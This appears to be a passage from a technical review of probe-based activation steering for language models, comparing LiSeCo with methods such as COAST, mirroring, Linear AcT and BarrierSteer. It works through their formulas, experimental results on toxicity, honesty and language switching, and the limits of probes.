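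COAST also keeps the activation's length fixed, because changing it can degrade the text, and requires a set cosine similarity with the target direction. The permitted activations then form a sphere instead of a flat surface, so the weighted formula no longer gives the answer in one step. The Lagrange conditions lead to a polynomial equation whose degree is nearly twice the activation's dimension, and such equations have no general formula for their roots. Nguyen and colleagues show that one could search for the roots numerically, but they find it faster to take small downhill steps along the sphere.

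The search starts from Slerp, which rotates the activation straight towards the target direction. Slerp is the solution when all directions are weighted equally.

Suppose an activation $(0.707, 0.707, 0)$ of length 1 has its third entry raised to 0.6, and the second-moment matrix is $\mathrm{diag}(4, 1, 1)$. Slerp shrinks the first two entries equally and ends at $(0.566, 0.566, 0.6)$. COAST changes the first entry less than the second, because changes to the first are weighted four times as heavily, and ends at about $(0.635, 0.486, 0.6)$. The collateral damage falls from 0.460 to 0.429, a reduction of only 7%, because raising the third entry contributes 0.36 under either method.

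The advantage over Slerp was similarly small in experiments. Nguyen and colleagues tested four models on a standard safety task, where steering succeeds if it changes a trained behaviour, and measured accuracy on six benchmarks of general ability.

| Model | Steering success: Slerp | COAST | Accuracy: Slerp | COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.7% | 52.1% | 66.0% | 65.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.7% | 54.8% | 60.1% | 60.4% |
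| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.6% | 6.9% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.3% | 19.5% | 71.9% | 72.2% |

The benchmarks have about 100 questions each, so most of these differences could be noise. COAST's benchmark accuracy was up to 20% higher than that of plain vector addition at the same rate of steering success. Since Slerp does almost as well as COAST, most of that gain probably comes from keeping the length fixed, not from the weighting.

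Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether their measure of collateral damage predicts lost ability. They steered Qwen2.5-14B at a range of strengths, with COAST and with vector addition, and plotted accuracy against collateral damage. The correlation was below $-0.9$ on every benchmark. However, stronger steering increases almost any measure of a correction's size, so plain Euclidean length might correlate just as well. Only a comparison between the two would show whether the weighting helps.

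Protecting too many directions can also weaken steering. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, steer the queries, the vectors that attention compares with the keys of earlier tokens. To avoid disturbing attention, they tried removing from the steering vector the directions in which the keys vary most. Removing directions that accounted for just 20% of the keys' variance preserved the model's other abilities but largely eliminated the steering effect.

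They then built a narrower penalty from the differences between the keys of important and unimportant tokens. With this penalty, steering kept over 95% of its effect, and the loss of ability was five to seven times smaller than with the original vector. So high-variance directions can contain both the information worth protecting and the effect the user wants, and a covariance computed from all the data cannot separate the two.

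### Stopping on the boundary or going past it

LiSeCo uses one threshold to decide both which activations to correct and where to put them. To move corrected activations further into the safe half-space, the user has to lower the threshold, which makes LiSeCo also correct activations that would have passed before. Herbster and colleagues separate the two decisions. They use probes with a bias and correct an activation only if the predicted probability of the unwanted trait is above one half.

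Let $z$ be the activation's raw score, including any bias, and $c$ the limit that triggers a correction. For $z > c$, the choice of landing point is a choice of $\Delta$:

- Stopping on the boundary means $\Delta = c - z$.
- Steering to a target means $\Delta = s - z$, where $s$ is a fixed score inside the safe half-space. Herbster and colleagues use the average score of well-behaved examples, moved $k$ standard deviations further to the safe side.
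- Mirroring means $\Delta = 2k(c - z)$. With $k = 1$, the activation lands as far inside the boundary as it was outside.

Mirroring with $k = 1/2$ is the same as stopping on the boundary.

Mirroring barely moves an activation that is just past the limit. Steering to a target moves the same activation all the way to $s$, even though an almost identical one on the safe side of the limit stays where it is. Mirroring also reverses the order of the corrected activations, so the one that was furthest past the limit lands deepest inside the safe half-space.

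*In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) chooses the landing point without a boundary. It pushes each activation along the difference in means as far as it can go while still resembling the examples with the desired behaviour. It measures resemblance by the Mahalanobis distance, $\sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}$, and sets the limit at the distance within which 95% of those examples lie. This limit gives a quadratic equation for the coefficient, so this rule has a closed formula too. If the line misses the permitted region, the method uses the point on the line closest to the desired examples.

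In the two-entry example, the safe and unsafe averages could be $(-2, -0.5)$ and $(2, 0.5)$, which differ by $(4, 1)$ as before. For the activation $(1, 1)$, the rules give these results:

| Rule | Landing point | Raw score | Predicted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop on the boundary | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Mirror, $k = 1$ | (−1, −1) | −2 | 0.12 |
| Target at the safe average, $k = 0$ | (−1.25, −1.25) | −2.5 | 0.08 |
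| In-Distribution Steering | (−6.8, −0.95) | −7.8 | 0.0004 |

The rule meant to keep activations plausible moves this activation much further than the other rules do, because its target is the far edge of the safe examples instead of the near edge.

Vogels and colleagues report better steering than MERA in five of six models, on average over seven multiple-choice and classification datasets. Like LiSeCo, MERA uses a linear probe, corrects only when necessary and computes the correction's strength in closed form.

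Herbster and colleagues tested their rules in Llama-3.3-70B with system prompts that told the model to be dishonest or dismissive. They corrected the activations of one layer and had another language model rate each answer from 0 to 100.

| Condition | Honesty | Coherence | Compassion | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good system prompt, no steering | 93 | 95 | 81 | 94 |
| Malicious system prompt, no steering | 24 | 94 | 25 | 88 |
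| Fixed vector | 75 | 89 | 78 | 87 |
| Steer to target | 77 | 87 | 75 | 91 |
| Mirror | 62 | 89 | 71 | 95 |

The fixed vector restored the traits about as well as the other methods, but it lowered scores on all three tests of general ability. Mirroring preserved ability best. Steering to a target also preserved it, except when used to steer Llama towards honesty. In that case, many activations from neutral text fell near or below the honesty boundary, so the method moved harmless tokens to a distant target. Mirroring moves such tokens only a little, which probably explains why it did less damage.

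All the steered results in the table come from correcting the prompt's activations as well as the answer's. When Herbster and colleagues corrected only the answer, honesty reached just 38 to 42 and compassion 62. This supports the earlier suspicion that uncorrected prompt tokens weaken LiSeCo, at least for prompts that ask for the unwanted behaviour.

The settings that worked best for honesty moved activations far inside the boundary. Mirroring worked best with $k = 4$, which puts an activation seven times as far inside the boundary as it was outside. The best target was 36 standard deviations beyond the average honest answer. The standard deviation was computed from activations averaged over whole answers, which vary less than those of single tokens, so 36 is less extreme than it sounds. Both settings were the largest tried, so moving activations even further might have raised honesty more.

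They did not test stopping on the boundary at a threshold of one half. But their results fit the preference for very strict thresholds in LiSeCo, since LiSeCo can land deeper into the safe half-space only by lowering the threshold.

The honesty direction also worked outside the setting it came from. On MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie, Llama's honesty score rose from 53.6% to 81.2% with a target and to 75.5% with mirroring. The same direction, taken from the original model, also helped a version of Llama that had become less honest after fine-tuning on risky financial advice. Its score rose from 46.2% to 79.4% with a target and to 74.6% with mirroring.

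### Linear-AcT and LoReFT in the same notation

Cheng and Amo Alonso show that several competing methods have the same algebraic form as LiSeCo. Linear AcT's correction is a matrix times the activation plus a constant vector:

$$\theta = Ax + \beta$$

For an unsafe activation, LiSeCo has this form with

$$A = -\frac{ww^\top}{\|w\|^2}, \qquad \beta = \frac{c}{\|w\|^2}\,w.$$

The proposition's formula for $\beta$ has $\|w\|$ where it should have $\|w\|^2$, as in the proof. A weighted distance gives the same form, with $A = -M^{-1}ww^\top/(w^\top M^{-1}w)$ and $\beta = c\,M^{-1}w/(w^\top M^{-1}w)$.

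Neither Linear AcT nor LiSeCo is a special case of the other. In Linear AcT, $A$ is diagonal, so the change to each entry depends only on that entry. LiSeCo's matrix usually has nonzero values off the diagonal, because every entry contributes to the raw score that determines the correction. For example, with $w = (1, 1)$ and a threshold of one half, the change to the first entry is $-(x_1 + x_2)/2$, which no diagonal matrix can reproduce. LiSeCo can only move activations along one line, so it cannot rescale thousands of entries separately, as Linear AcT can.

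Linear AcT fits $A$ and $\beta$ separately for each entry of the activation. If the wanted and unwanted examples have the same spread, $A$ is zero and the correction shifts every activation by the difference in means. The activation $(1, 1)$ then moves by $(-4, -1)$ to $(-3, 0)$.

LoReFT is a fine-tuning method that learns an edit to the prompt's activations. Its correction is

$$\theta = R^\top(Wx + b - Rx),$$

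where the rows of $R$ are a few perpendicular directions of length 1, and $W$ and $b$ determine the desired position along each of them. Cheng and Amo Alonso prove that this is the shortest $\theta$ for which $R(x+\theta) = Wx + b$. Setting $W = 0$ and using the single row $w/\|w\|$ with $b = c/\|w\|$ gives LiSeCo's step, but without the check that leaves safe activations alone.

Their result reveals less about LoReFT than the word "shortest" suggests. Any edit confined to a few directions is the shortest way to reach its own coordinates along those directions. What matters is where the coordinates come from, and LoReFT learns them from examples of desired outputs instead of from a limit that the user sets. The formula is still useful for extending LiSeCo. If the user wants to set several raw scores at once, with targets $\tau$, the cheapest correction is

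$$\theta = M^{-1}R^\top(RM^{-1}R^\top)^{-1}(\tau - Rx),$$

provided that no row of $R$ is a combination of the others.

### Curved boundaries

*Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) replaces the linear probe with a small five-layer neural network, so the boundary between safe and unsafe activations can have almost any shape. The network's output $B(x)$, called a barrier, is meant to be at least 0 for safe activations and negative for unsafe ones.

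The gradient $\nabla B(x)$ replaces the probe weights, but it changes from one activation to the next. Suppose the safe region is a disc of radius 1 around the origin, with $B(x) = 1 - \|x\|^2$, and the activation is $(2, 0)$. Then $B = -3$ and the gradient is $(-4, 0)$. Treating $B$ as linear gives a step of $(-0.75, 0)$, which ends at $(1.25, 0)$, still outside the disc. DeepFool repeats the step to correct for this, but BarrierSteer takes only one step per token to save time.

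Its step also takes into account how the activation has changed since the previous token. Let $x^-$ be that token's activation at the same layer. BarrierSteer looks for the change $u$ that solves

$$\min_u\ \|u - (x - x^-)\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla B(x)\cdot u + k\,B(x) \ge 0,$$

and replaces $x$ with $x^- + u$. The constant $k$ sets the strength. This is again a projection onto a half-space, so for a single barrier the solution has the same closed form as LiSeCo's.

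Suppose, for example, that the barrier is flat, the raw score must be at most 0, the current score is 2 and $k$ is 0.01, the value in their main experiments. If the previous token's score was $-1$, the corrected score is $-1.02$, which is safe, but a previous score of 1.5 gives a corrected score of 1.48, which is still above 0.

Tran and colleagues acknowledge that one step may not reach the safe region. They prove that the step keeps safe activations safe and brings unsafe ones closer to safety, provided that the barrier is smooth and that the difference between neighbouring tokens' activations closely approximates how the activation is changing. The second condition is demanding because the proof starts the step from the current activation and the algorithm starts it from the previous token's, so the two need to be close, but neighbouring tokens can have very different activations. Even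 when both conditions hold, the result covers only the learned barrier, and Tran and colleagues state that it gives no worst-case guarantee about the text.

LiSeCo gives the stronger guarantee for activations, because its corrected activations always satisfy the probe. But a curved barrier may better match what people mean by unsafe. Tran and colleagues tested this in Qwen2-1.5B on 1,120 new prompts, with one barrier for each of 14 categories of harm. Without steering, 22.8% of the answers were harmful. With the 14 constraints merged into one, linear barriers reduced this to 2.9% and neural barriers to 0.9%. Enforcing the constraints separately gave a wider gap, with 8.9% of answers harmful under linear barriers and 1.8% under neural ones.

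The merged version depends on a smoothing constant $\kappa$:

$$B(x) = -\frac{1}{\kappa}\ln\sum_{j=1}^{14} e^{-\kappa B_j(x)}$$

The merged value is always below the lowest of the 14, so keeping it above 0 satisfies every constraint. But a small $\kappa$ requires a large margin. For an activation exactly on all 14 boundaries, $B$ is $-2.6$ with $\kappa = 1$ and $-264$ with $\kappa = 0.01$, the setting that gave the 0.9% result. Harmful answers rose to 4.3% at $\kappa = 1$ and 9.0% at $\kappa = 5$. Tran and colleagues attribute this to a small $\kappa$ taking more of the barriers into account. The larger margin could also explain it, because it pushes activations harder towards the safe side, much as a stricter threshold does in LiSeCo.

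## Measured effects on generated text

The lemma that connects LiSeCo's corrected activations to the finished text relies on a condition that real models are unlikely to meet, so the evidence for the method has to come from experiments. Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested LiSeCo on Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, three base models trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. Each model continued short prompts with up to 100 new tokens. The aim was to avoid toxicity, avoid negative sentiment, or switch from English to Spanish.

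In the toxicity test set, half the prompts led to a toxic continuation when the model ran without control, and half led to a harmless one. The size of this set varies between models, probably because they write different continuations. In the language test set, half the prompts are in English and half in Spanish.

| Task | Test prompts per model | External scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 160 to 186 | RoBERTa toxicity classifier |
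| Negative sentiment | 500 | RoBERTa sentiment classifier for tweets |
| English to Spanish | 200 | XLM-RoBERTa language identifier |

The measure of naturalness is again perplexity under Qwen-2.5-3B, which took no part in writing the texts.

Cheng and colleagues compared LiSeCo with four baselines: no control, instruction-tuned versions of the same models, Activation Addition (ActAdd) and Linear AcT. They prompted the instruction-tuned models to continue the text with care and respect and avoid harmful or negative content, or to continue it in Spanish. For ActAdd, they derived a vector from a pair of words, such as "toxicity" and "kindness" or "hello" and "hola", and added it only at the first token position. ActAdd worked best at layer 15 with a strength of 1, out of 18 combinations of layer and strength.

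For sentiment, the appendix lists ActAdd's source word as "optimism" and its target as "despair", which would push the text toward despair instead of optimism. The other two pairs go from the unwanted attribute to the wanted one, so the order is probably a misprint. But if the code uses the same order, ActAdd's sentiment results are useless as a comparison.

### Texts that needed steering and texts that did not

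In all three tasks, stricter thresholds left fewer texts with the unwanted attribute, but the scores moved in different ways. For sentiment, lowering the threshold gradually shifted the whole distribution towards less negative scores. Toxicity and language scores cluster at the two ends of the scale, so a lower threshold mainly changed how many texts fell in each cluster. Cheng and colleagues suspect that binary labels in the training data cause the clustering. For language, a simpler explanation is that few texts are half Spanish. Requesting a score between 0.4 and 0.6 therefore has a fairly clear meaning for sentiment, but very little meaning for language.

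The Spanish prompts may inflate the averages in the layer comparison. If half the prompts behind Gemma's 0.92 were Spanish and all of those texts stayed Spanish, the average on the English prompts would be about 0.84.

LiSeCo most clearly outperforms the other methods on texts that were already safe, where it barely changed the safety scores or naturalness. The prompted instruction-tuned models and ActAdd made safe texts less natural, as did Linear AcT to a lesser extent. Cheng and colleagues attribute LiSeCo's advantage to the fact that it leaves safe activations unchanged, but that can't be the whole explanation at the strictest settings. With a threshold of 0.005, LiSeCo corrects an activation even if the probe estimates only a 1% chance of toxicity, and many activations in harmless text are probably above that threshold. However, the corrections to these activations are small, which may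 matter as much for preserving safe text as leaving other activations unchanged.

In the 2024 experiments, LiSeCo with a threshold of 0.01 matched the instruction-tuned version of Llama on texts that would otherwise have been toxic. The paper calls instruction tuning the gold standard, so matching it is a good result for a method whose probes take about an hour to train for all 32 layers of a model, once the activations are stored.

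The published examples show how the methods differ in style. Given the prompt "Every Monday we publish the most unbelievable stories", Mistral-7B without control continues with tales "of climbing stupidity". With LiSeCo at a threshold of 0.01, these become tales of climbing "weirdness and hubris", which keeps the subject but removes the insult. With ActAdd, both Mistral and Llama write stories about kindness, because the steering vector came from the word "kindness". With Linear AcT, Gemma-2-2B reports a theft from an Amazon warehouse in which two people were killed, which is hardly gentler than what it writes without control. Each example is a single continuation, and LiSeCo doesn't always keep the subject either. It turned Llama's football story into an invitation to join an online community.

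The toxicity results also rest on few texts, with only 80 to 93 prompts per model in the half that would have been toxic. If a method leaves 20% of those texts toxic, the standard error is about 4 percentage points, and two methods would have to differ by roughly 12 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The sentiment set is large enough to detect differences of about 7 points.

### A scorer that labels and judges

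In the 2026 setup, the external scorer's ratings define the attribute that the probes learn to predict, although the toxicity comments also came with human labels. The same scorer rates the finished text to determine whether the steering worked, so the evaluation hides any error that the probe and the scorer share.

A scorer might rate every mention of sexual violence as toxic, including sober news reports. A probe trained on those ratings would learn the same rule, LiSeCo would steer the model away from such reports, and the toxicity scores would improve. Something like this may have happened with the "unbelievable stories" prompt. Gemma's uncontrolled continuation is a news item about a former teacher charged with sexual assault. With LiSeCo, it is about a man who stole a cow and tried to sell it as his pet dog. The second text is more pleasant, but the first was not abusive, and the score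 doesn't show whether LiSeCo removed toxicity or changed the subject. The scores would also miss the opposite error, toxic text that neither classifier detects, such as polite contempt.

LiSeCo also has an advantage over ActAdd and the instruction-tuned models because its probes were trained on ratings from the same scorer used in the evaluation, while the other methods were not trained on those ratings. In 2024, Cheng and colleagues judged toxicity with a separate classifier trained on tweets, and its ratings agreed only weakly with those of the probes. Testing with a second scorer from a different source, or with a few hundred human judgments, would show how much of the 2026 improvement depends on using the same scorer for training and evaluation.

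The scorer also assigns prompts to the toxic half, based on whether one uncontrolled continuation got a high toxicity score. For many of these prompts, another continuation might well have been harmless, so almost any disturbance of the model would appear to detoxify the texts, while rarely turning the harmless half toxic. The models chose each token from a narrow set of likely candidates, which keeps repeated runs similar and limits the problem. However, none of the four baselines pushes the activations by the same distance in a random direction, which would have measured this effect. The language task largely avoids the problem because random disturbances don't turn English text into Spanish.

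### Human ratings and speed in the 2024 version

The 2024 experiments were smaller, with 50 new tokens per prompt and only 25 to 37 would-be toxic continuations per model. They included Pythia-6.9B instead of Gemma. But they also included two measurements that the 2026 version lacks.

Cheng, Baroni and Amo Alonso rated the naturalness of the texts themselves, from 1 (gibberish) to 5 (completely natural), without being told which method had produced each one. LiSeCo's texts stayed fairly natural, though ratings fell at stricter thresholds, most visibly in Mistral. The blinding can't have worked perfectly, because ActAdd's output consisted largely of repeated fragments such as "nesses nesses", which anyone who knew the methods would have recognised. ActAdd was also a weaker baseline than it needed to be, because the lowest strength they tried in 2024 was 3, and the setting that worked best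 in 2026 was 1.

In a sample of 500 continuations, perplexity did not correlate with the human ratings, because endless repetition is easy for a language model to predict and so gets a low, seemingly good perplexity. The 2026 version still relies on perplexity. This is less risky than it would have been in 2024, since the newer experiments penalise repeated tokens during generation and use a milder ActAdd, but low perplexity alone still doesn't prove that a person would find the text natural.

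In 2024, LiSeCo produced broken text for the "unbelievable stories" prompt. Mistral's continuation ended in a garbled word and a long row of quotation marks at a threshold of 0.1, and it was worse at 0.01. The 2026 continuations are fluent at both thresholds. The older version corrected every layer, while the newer one skips the first eight, which fits the earlier finding that correcting Mistral's early layers makes its text much less natural. Switching from always choosing the most likely token to sampling with a repetition penalty probably helped too.

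The other measurement was speed. The table shows the average seconds per token when the model generates one text at a time, with LiSeCo at a threshold of 0.1.

| Model | No control | ActAdd | Instruction-tuned | LiSeCo | Increase with LiSeCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.095 | 0.090 | – | 0.109 | 15% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.113 | 0.118 | 0.119 | 0.132 | 17% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.157 | 0.159 | 0.162 | 0.169 | 8% |

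LiSeCo was the slowest method in every model, by a small margin. Differences of about 0.005 seconds mean little, since ActAdd seems to make Pythia faster than no control.

The delay is about half a millisecond per layer, much longer than the little extra arithmetic should take. Most of it is probably software overhead, such as stopping at each layer to check whether a correction is needed. A better implementation could compute the correction every time and multiply it by zero when the activation is safe. The percentages may therefore reflect the 2024 code more than the method.

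### Steering between languages in eight models

The largest test of LiSeCo so far concerns language rather than safety. Michaelov and colleagues applied it to eight multilingual models and all twelve ordered pairs of English, Spanish, Hindi and Chinese, with 1,512 test items per pair, or more than 18,000 per model. The whole project took about 7,000 hours of GPU time.

The test items come from XStoryCloze, a set of short stories in several languages, each with one plausible and one implausible ending. The model reads a story in the source language without its last sentence and has to write that sentence in the target language. The model gets no instruction about the target language, so any switch has to come from the steering.

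A generated sentence counts as a success only if it passes three tests:

- A language identifier names the target language as the most likely one.
- The sentence is well formed. Its log-perplexity under a simple model based on word sequences must be no more than two standard deviations above the average for unsteered text in that language.
- Its meaning fits the story. A multilingual sentence encoder, which turns sentences into vectors, must place it closer to the plausible ending than to the implausible one.

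The second test avoids a problem that arose with perplexity in 2024. Michaelov and colleagues chose a word-sequence model because neural language models are prone to repetition and might rate repetitive text too favourably. The language identifier is also separate from the probes, which were trained on 997 paired sentences whose language was already known, so the same tool did not both label the training data and score the generated text.

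The third test is easier to pass by chance, because a fluent sentence unrelated to the story would be closer to the plausible ending about half the time. A combined score of 50% could therefore mean that the model switched language perfectly but produced text unrelated to the story.

The smallest correction may preserve meaning if the semantic hub hypothesis is true. Under this hypothesis, which Michaelov and colleagues take from earlier work, a sentence's activation is closer to its translation's activation than to that of an unrelated sentence in the other language. The nearest point on the target language's side should then keep most of the content. This is only plausible, because the nearest point on a flat boundary may not be close to any translation.

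In a preliminary search over many settings on Llama-3.2-1B, LiSeCo worked best with very strict thresholds at all or most layers, whereas difference-in-means steering worked best at a single layer in the last third of the model, with a coefficient of 1. Feedback probably explains the difference. LiSeCo's later corrections add only what is still missing, whereas a fixed vector added at ten layers accumulates in the residual stream. However, the smallest coefficient tested was 0.5, which is still large for a vector added at ten layers, so the main comparison may also have needed multi-layer difference-in-means steering with a smaller coefficient.

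For that test, they chose the best layer for difference in means for each model. They ran two versions of LiSeCo, one with a threshold tuned to each model and one with the threshold fixed at $10^{-8}$. The tuning used English, Spanish and Hindi stories, and Chinese appeared only in the test.

| Model | Better method | Best LiSeCo threshold |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM 7.1B | LiSeCo | $10^{-8}$ |
| Llama-3.1 8B | LiSeCo | $10^{-5}$ |
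| Llama-3.2 3B | LiSeCo | $10^{-6}$ |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | LiSeCo | $10^{-8}$ |
| Tiny-Aya-Base | LiSeCo | $10^{-8}$ |
| Qwen-3 8B | no clear difference | $10^{-8}$ |
| EuroLLM 9B | difference in means | $10^{-8}$ |
| Gemma-3 1B | difference in means | $10^{-8}$ |

In the five models where LiSeCo won, even its untuned version beat difference in means with a tuned layer. This is a practical advantage, since searching for a layer requires generating and scoring many texts for every new model. However, Michaelov and colleagues selected the common threshold on training stories using the same eight models. It was also the strictest they tried, and six models did best with it, so a stricter one might have worked better.

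The best thresholds, $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-8}$, correspond to limits of $-11.5$ and $-18.4$ on the raw score, so they are closer together than their thousandfold difference suggests. This may be why one setting worked tolerably well for most models.

### Why the target language matters

Results differed widely between target languages, which the averages don't show. LiSeCo could steer every model into English. In EuroLLM it worked only for English targets and from English to Spanish, and Gemma-3 had a milder form of the same problem. With Hindi as the target, LiSeCo did better than difference in means in the Llama models but worse in Qwen-3.

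Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the cause is using a two-class probe in a multilingual model. A probe trained on English and Hindi divides the whole activation space between those two, so activations for French, Chinese and every other language also fall on one side or the other. The smallest correction only has to cross the boundary, and the "Hindi" side may consist largely of activations unrelated to Hindi. They argue that English is affected less because it dominates the training data and may occupy more of the space, which could make it easier to separate from everything else.

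Under this explanation, the model leaves English but ends up in the wrong part of the other side of the boundary, so the failed sentences should be in third languages, as when Gemma-2-2B produced Portuguese after an English-to-Spanish correction. If they are still in English, the boundary is probably not the problem, and the probe may have found a direction that the model doesn't use to choose its output language. Michaelov and colleagues also raise this possibility. Sorting the failures by language would help distinguish the two explanations, and the language identifier's output already contains most of the information needed.

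A probe with one class per language would address the first problem but would lose the closed formula for the smallest correction. A simpler option is to keep two classes and train the probe on Hindi against a mix of all other languages. The boundary would stay flat, so the formula would still apply, and fewer activations from other languages would fall on the Hindi side.

### Tests by other groups

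As of December 2026, no independent group appears to have tested LiSeCo on a safety task. The multilingual study is not fully independent, since it shares an author, Amo Alonso, with the original LiSeCo paper and its experiments build on the original code. It extends the evidence to newer models such as Qwen-3 and Gemma-3, but only for language.

Other researchers discuss LiSeCo without running it. In their survey, Nosrati and colleagues credit it with "provable guarantees" and rank it above ordinary activation steering for fine-grained control. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* criticizes LiSeCo's large perturbations, citing other steering research as support.

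*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) uses an evaluation that would suit LiSeCo. It measures the toxicity of text generated by Gemma-2-2B and two sizes of Qwen-2.5, and checks for lost ability using perplexity on 20,000 Wikipedia sentences and accuracy on MMLU. The paper combines its own technique with three other steering methods, including Contrastive Activation Addition, but not with LiSeCo.

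In its original evaluation, MERA, a similar probe-based method, gave higher accuracy than difference-in-means steering. But Vogels and colleagues note that the evaluation concentrated on supervised tasks with known answers and did not measure whether open-ended text stayed plausible.

The published LiSeCo results also cover only models of up to about 9 billion parameters. The safety experiments applied LiSeCo to base models and used instruction-tuned models as baselines. Because people mostly use instruction-tuned models, the useful comparison would be between instruction-tuned models with and without LiSeCo.

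## Whether the network uses the direction the probe reads

A probe is trained only to match the labels, without involving the network's later layers. It can therefore rely on any feature that correlates with the label, including one that has no influence on the next token. LiSeCo's probes are especially prone to this problem because their labels are ratings of text the model has already read, while the correction is meant to change the text it generates next.

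### A probe that weights the wrong feature

Suppose an activation has two entries, A and B. The later layers produce an insult whenever A is positive. B records whether the text so far contains a swearword, and it has no effect on the later layers' output. In the training data, every toxic comment contains a swearword and no harmless comment does, so B is 1 for all toxic comments and −1 for all harmless ones. A is also either 1 or −1, but it is 1 for only 80% of toxic comments and −1 for only 80% of harmless ones.

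Cross-entropy training puts most of the weight on B. The weight on A levels off at about 0.7, while the weight on B keeps growing as long as training runs, because relying on B never causes a mistake. If training stops at $w = (0.7, 7)$, the probe classifies every comment correctly.

During generation, the activation $(1, 1)$ has a raw score of 7.7. A threshold of 0.1 permits −2.2, so the smallest correction is

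$$\theta^* = \frac{-2.2 - 7.7}{0.7^2 + 7^2}\,(0.7,\ 7) \approx (-0.14,\ -1.40).$$

The corrected activation is $(0.86, -0.40)$. The probe's prediction is now 0.1, as the user asked, but A is still positive and the model writes the same insult. A step of the same length that changed only A would have lowered it to −0.41 and prevented the insult.

A probe that weighted only A would have given the useful direction, but it would have classified only 80% of the comments correctly, so anyone choosing between the two probes by accuracy would pick the wrong one. The difference in means does better here because it includes every feature that differs between the classes, even one that adds little to the classification. It points along $(1.2, 2)$, and moving in that direction to the same threshold lowers A to 0.20, which is much closer to the level needed to stop the insult but still not low enough.

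### Earlier evidence from grammar

Researchers who used probes to study grammar ran into this problem several years before LiSeCo. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still identified the tense of new sentences from the networks' vectors with 78% to 83% accuracy, about the same as for networks trained on mixed tenses. Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with, since accuracy fell to 60% to 63% when those vectors were random instead. Guessing would give 50%.

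In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested more directly whether a network uses a property. They removed the property from the activations of BERT, an older language model, and measured how well the model still predicted words. One deletion rarely removes a property completely, so they fitted a linear classifier, deleted the directions it used, and repeated this on what was left until no classifier did noticeably better than guessing the most common class. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

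| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction, unedited | Property removed | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine part of speech | 89.5% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes can find phrase boundaries easily, but removing this information did not harm BERT's predictions. Named entities had the highest probe accuracy but mattered far less to the predictions than parts of speech. With a sixth property included, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with importance, though six properties are too few to establish much either way. These results are for unmasked words. When BERT had to predict masked words, as it was trained to do, removing phrase boundaries lowered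 its accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 percentage points, so it may use them a little.

### A constraint that is easy to decode

Many language models answer "walk" when asked whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, although the car has to be there. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) used 100 scenarios with a hidden constraint of this kind, each paired with a version with the constraint removed. Linear probes at the best layer distinguished the two versions on unseen scenarios with 94.5% accuracy in Qwen3-14B and 88.0% in GPT-OSS-20B.

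They then checked whether a larger projection onto the probe's direction went with a stronger preference for the correct answer over the tempting one. The rank correlation was 0.125 in Qwen and 0.224 in GPT-OSS, below the 0.30 they had decided in advance to require. At the layer with the highest correlation, it was 0.242 in Qwen and 0.302 in GPT-OSS. The paper describes both as below 0.30, but the GPT-OSS value is slightly above it.

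These correlations may be weaker evidence than they look. Qwen's average preference is similar in both versions of the scenarios, which suggests that preference is defined as favoring the right answer over the wrong one in each version. If the correlation pools the two versions, it could be low even for a model that used the constraint perfectly, because that model would strongly prefer the right answer whether or not the constraint applied.

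In a second experiment, Li and colleagues ran a prompt that states the constraint outright, copied the last token's activation at the probe's best layer, and pasted it into the run on the prompt that leaves the constraint implicit. In Qwen, this intervention multiplied the odds of the correct answer over the tempting one by about 590. In GPT-OSS, it changed them by less than 10%, well within the noise. Qwen had the lower correlation, so the correlations would have predicted the opposite ranking.

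Pasting replaces the whole activation, so the success in Qwen doesn't show that the probe's direction was responsible. The failure in GPT-OSS is more informative about LiSeCo, because if replacing all of an activation's entries leaves the answer unchanged, moving the activation a short way along one direction at the same layer probably won't change it either. But Li and colleagues edited only one layer, while LiSeCo corrects many by default, and they acknowledge that editing several might have worked.

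### Refitting the probe after an edit

To test whether a network uses a probe's direction, researchers often delete the direction and check whether the network gets worse at its task. Deletion sets the raw score of every activation to zero. LiSeCo does the same to unsafe activations when the threshold is one half. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, shows that this test can wrongly suggest either that the network uses the direction or that it doesn't, because deletion doesn't remove the information.

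Jiang trained small networks on tasks such as parity (tracking whether a string contains an even or odd number of ones). After deleting the probe's direction, Jiang fitted a new probe to the edited activations. In one network, the old probe was 98.7% accurate and the new one 98.8%. Across all tasks and architectures, the new probe's accuracy was within 2 percentage points of the old one's in 58 of 60 runs.

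A probe may read a direction the network doesn't use if the network stores the same fact twice. Suppose $y$ is the attribute, the activation is $(y, y)$, and the probe uses only the first entry. Deleting that entry leaves $(0, y)$, and a new probe can read $y$ from the second. The deletion breaks the network's output if the network relies on the first entry but has no effect if it relies on the second, even though the network needs $y$ in both cases.

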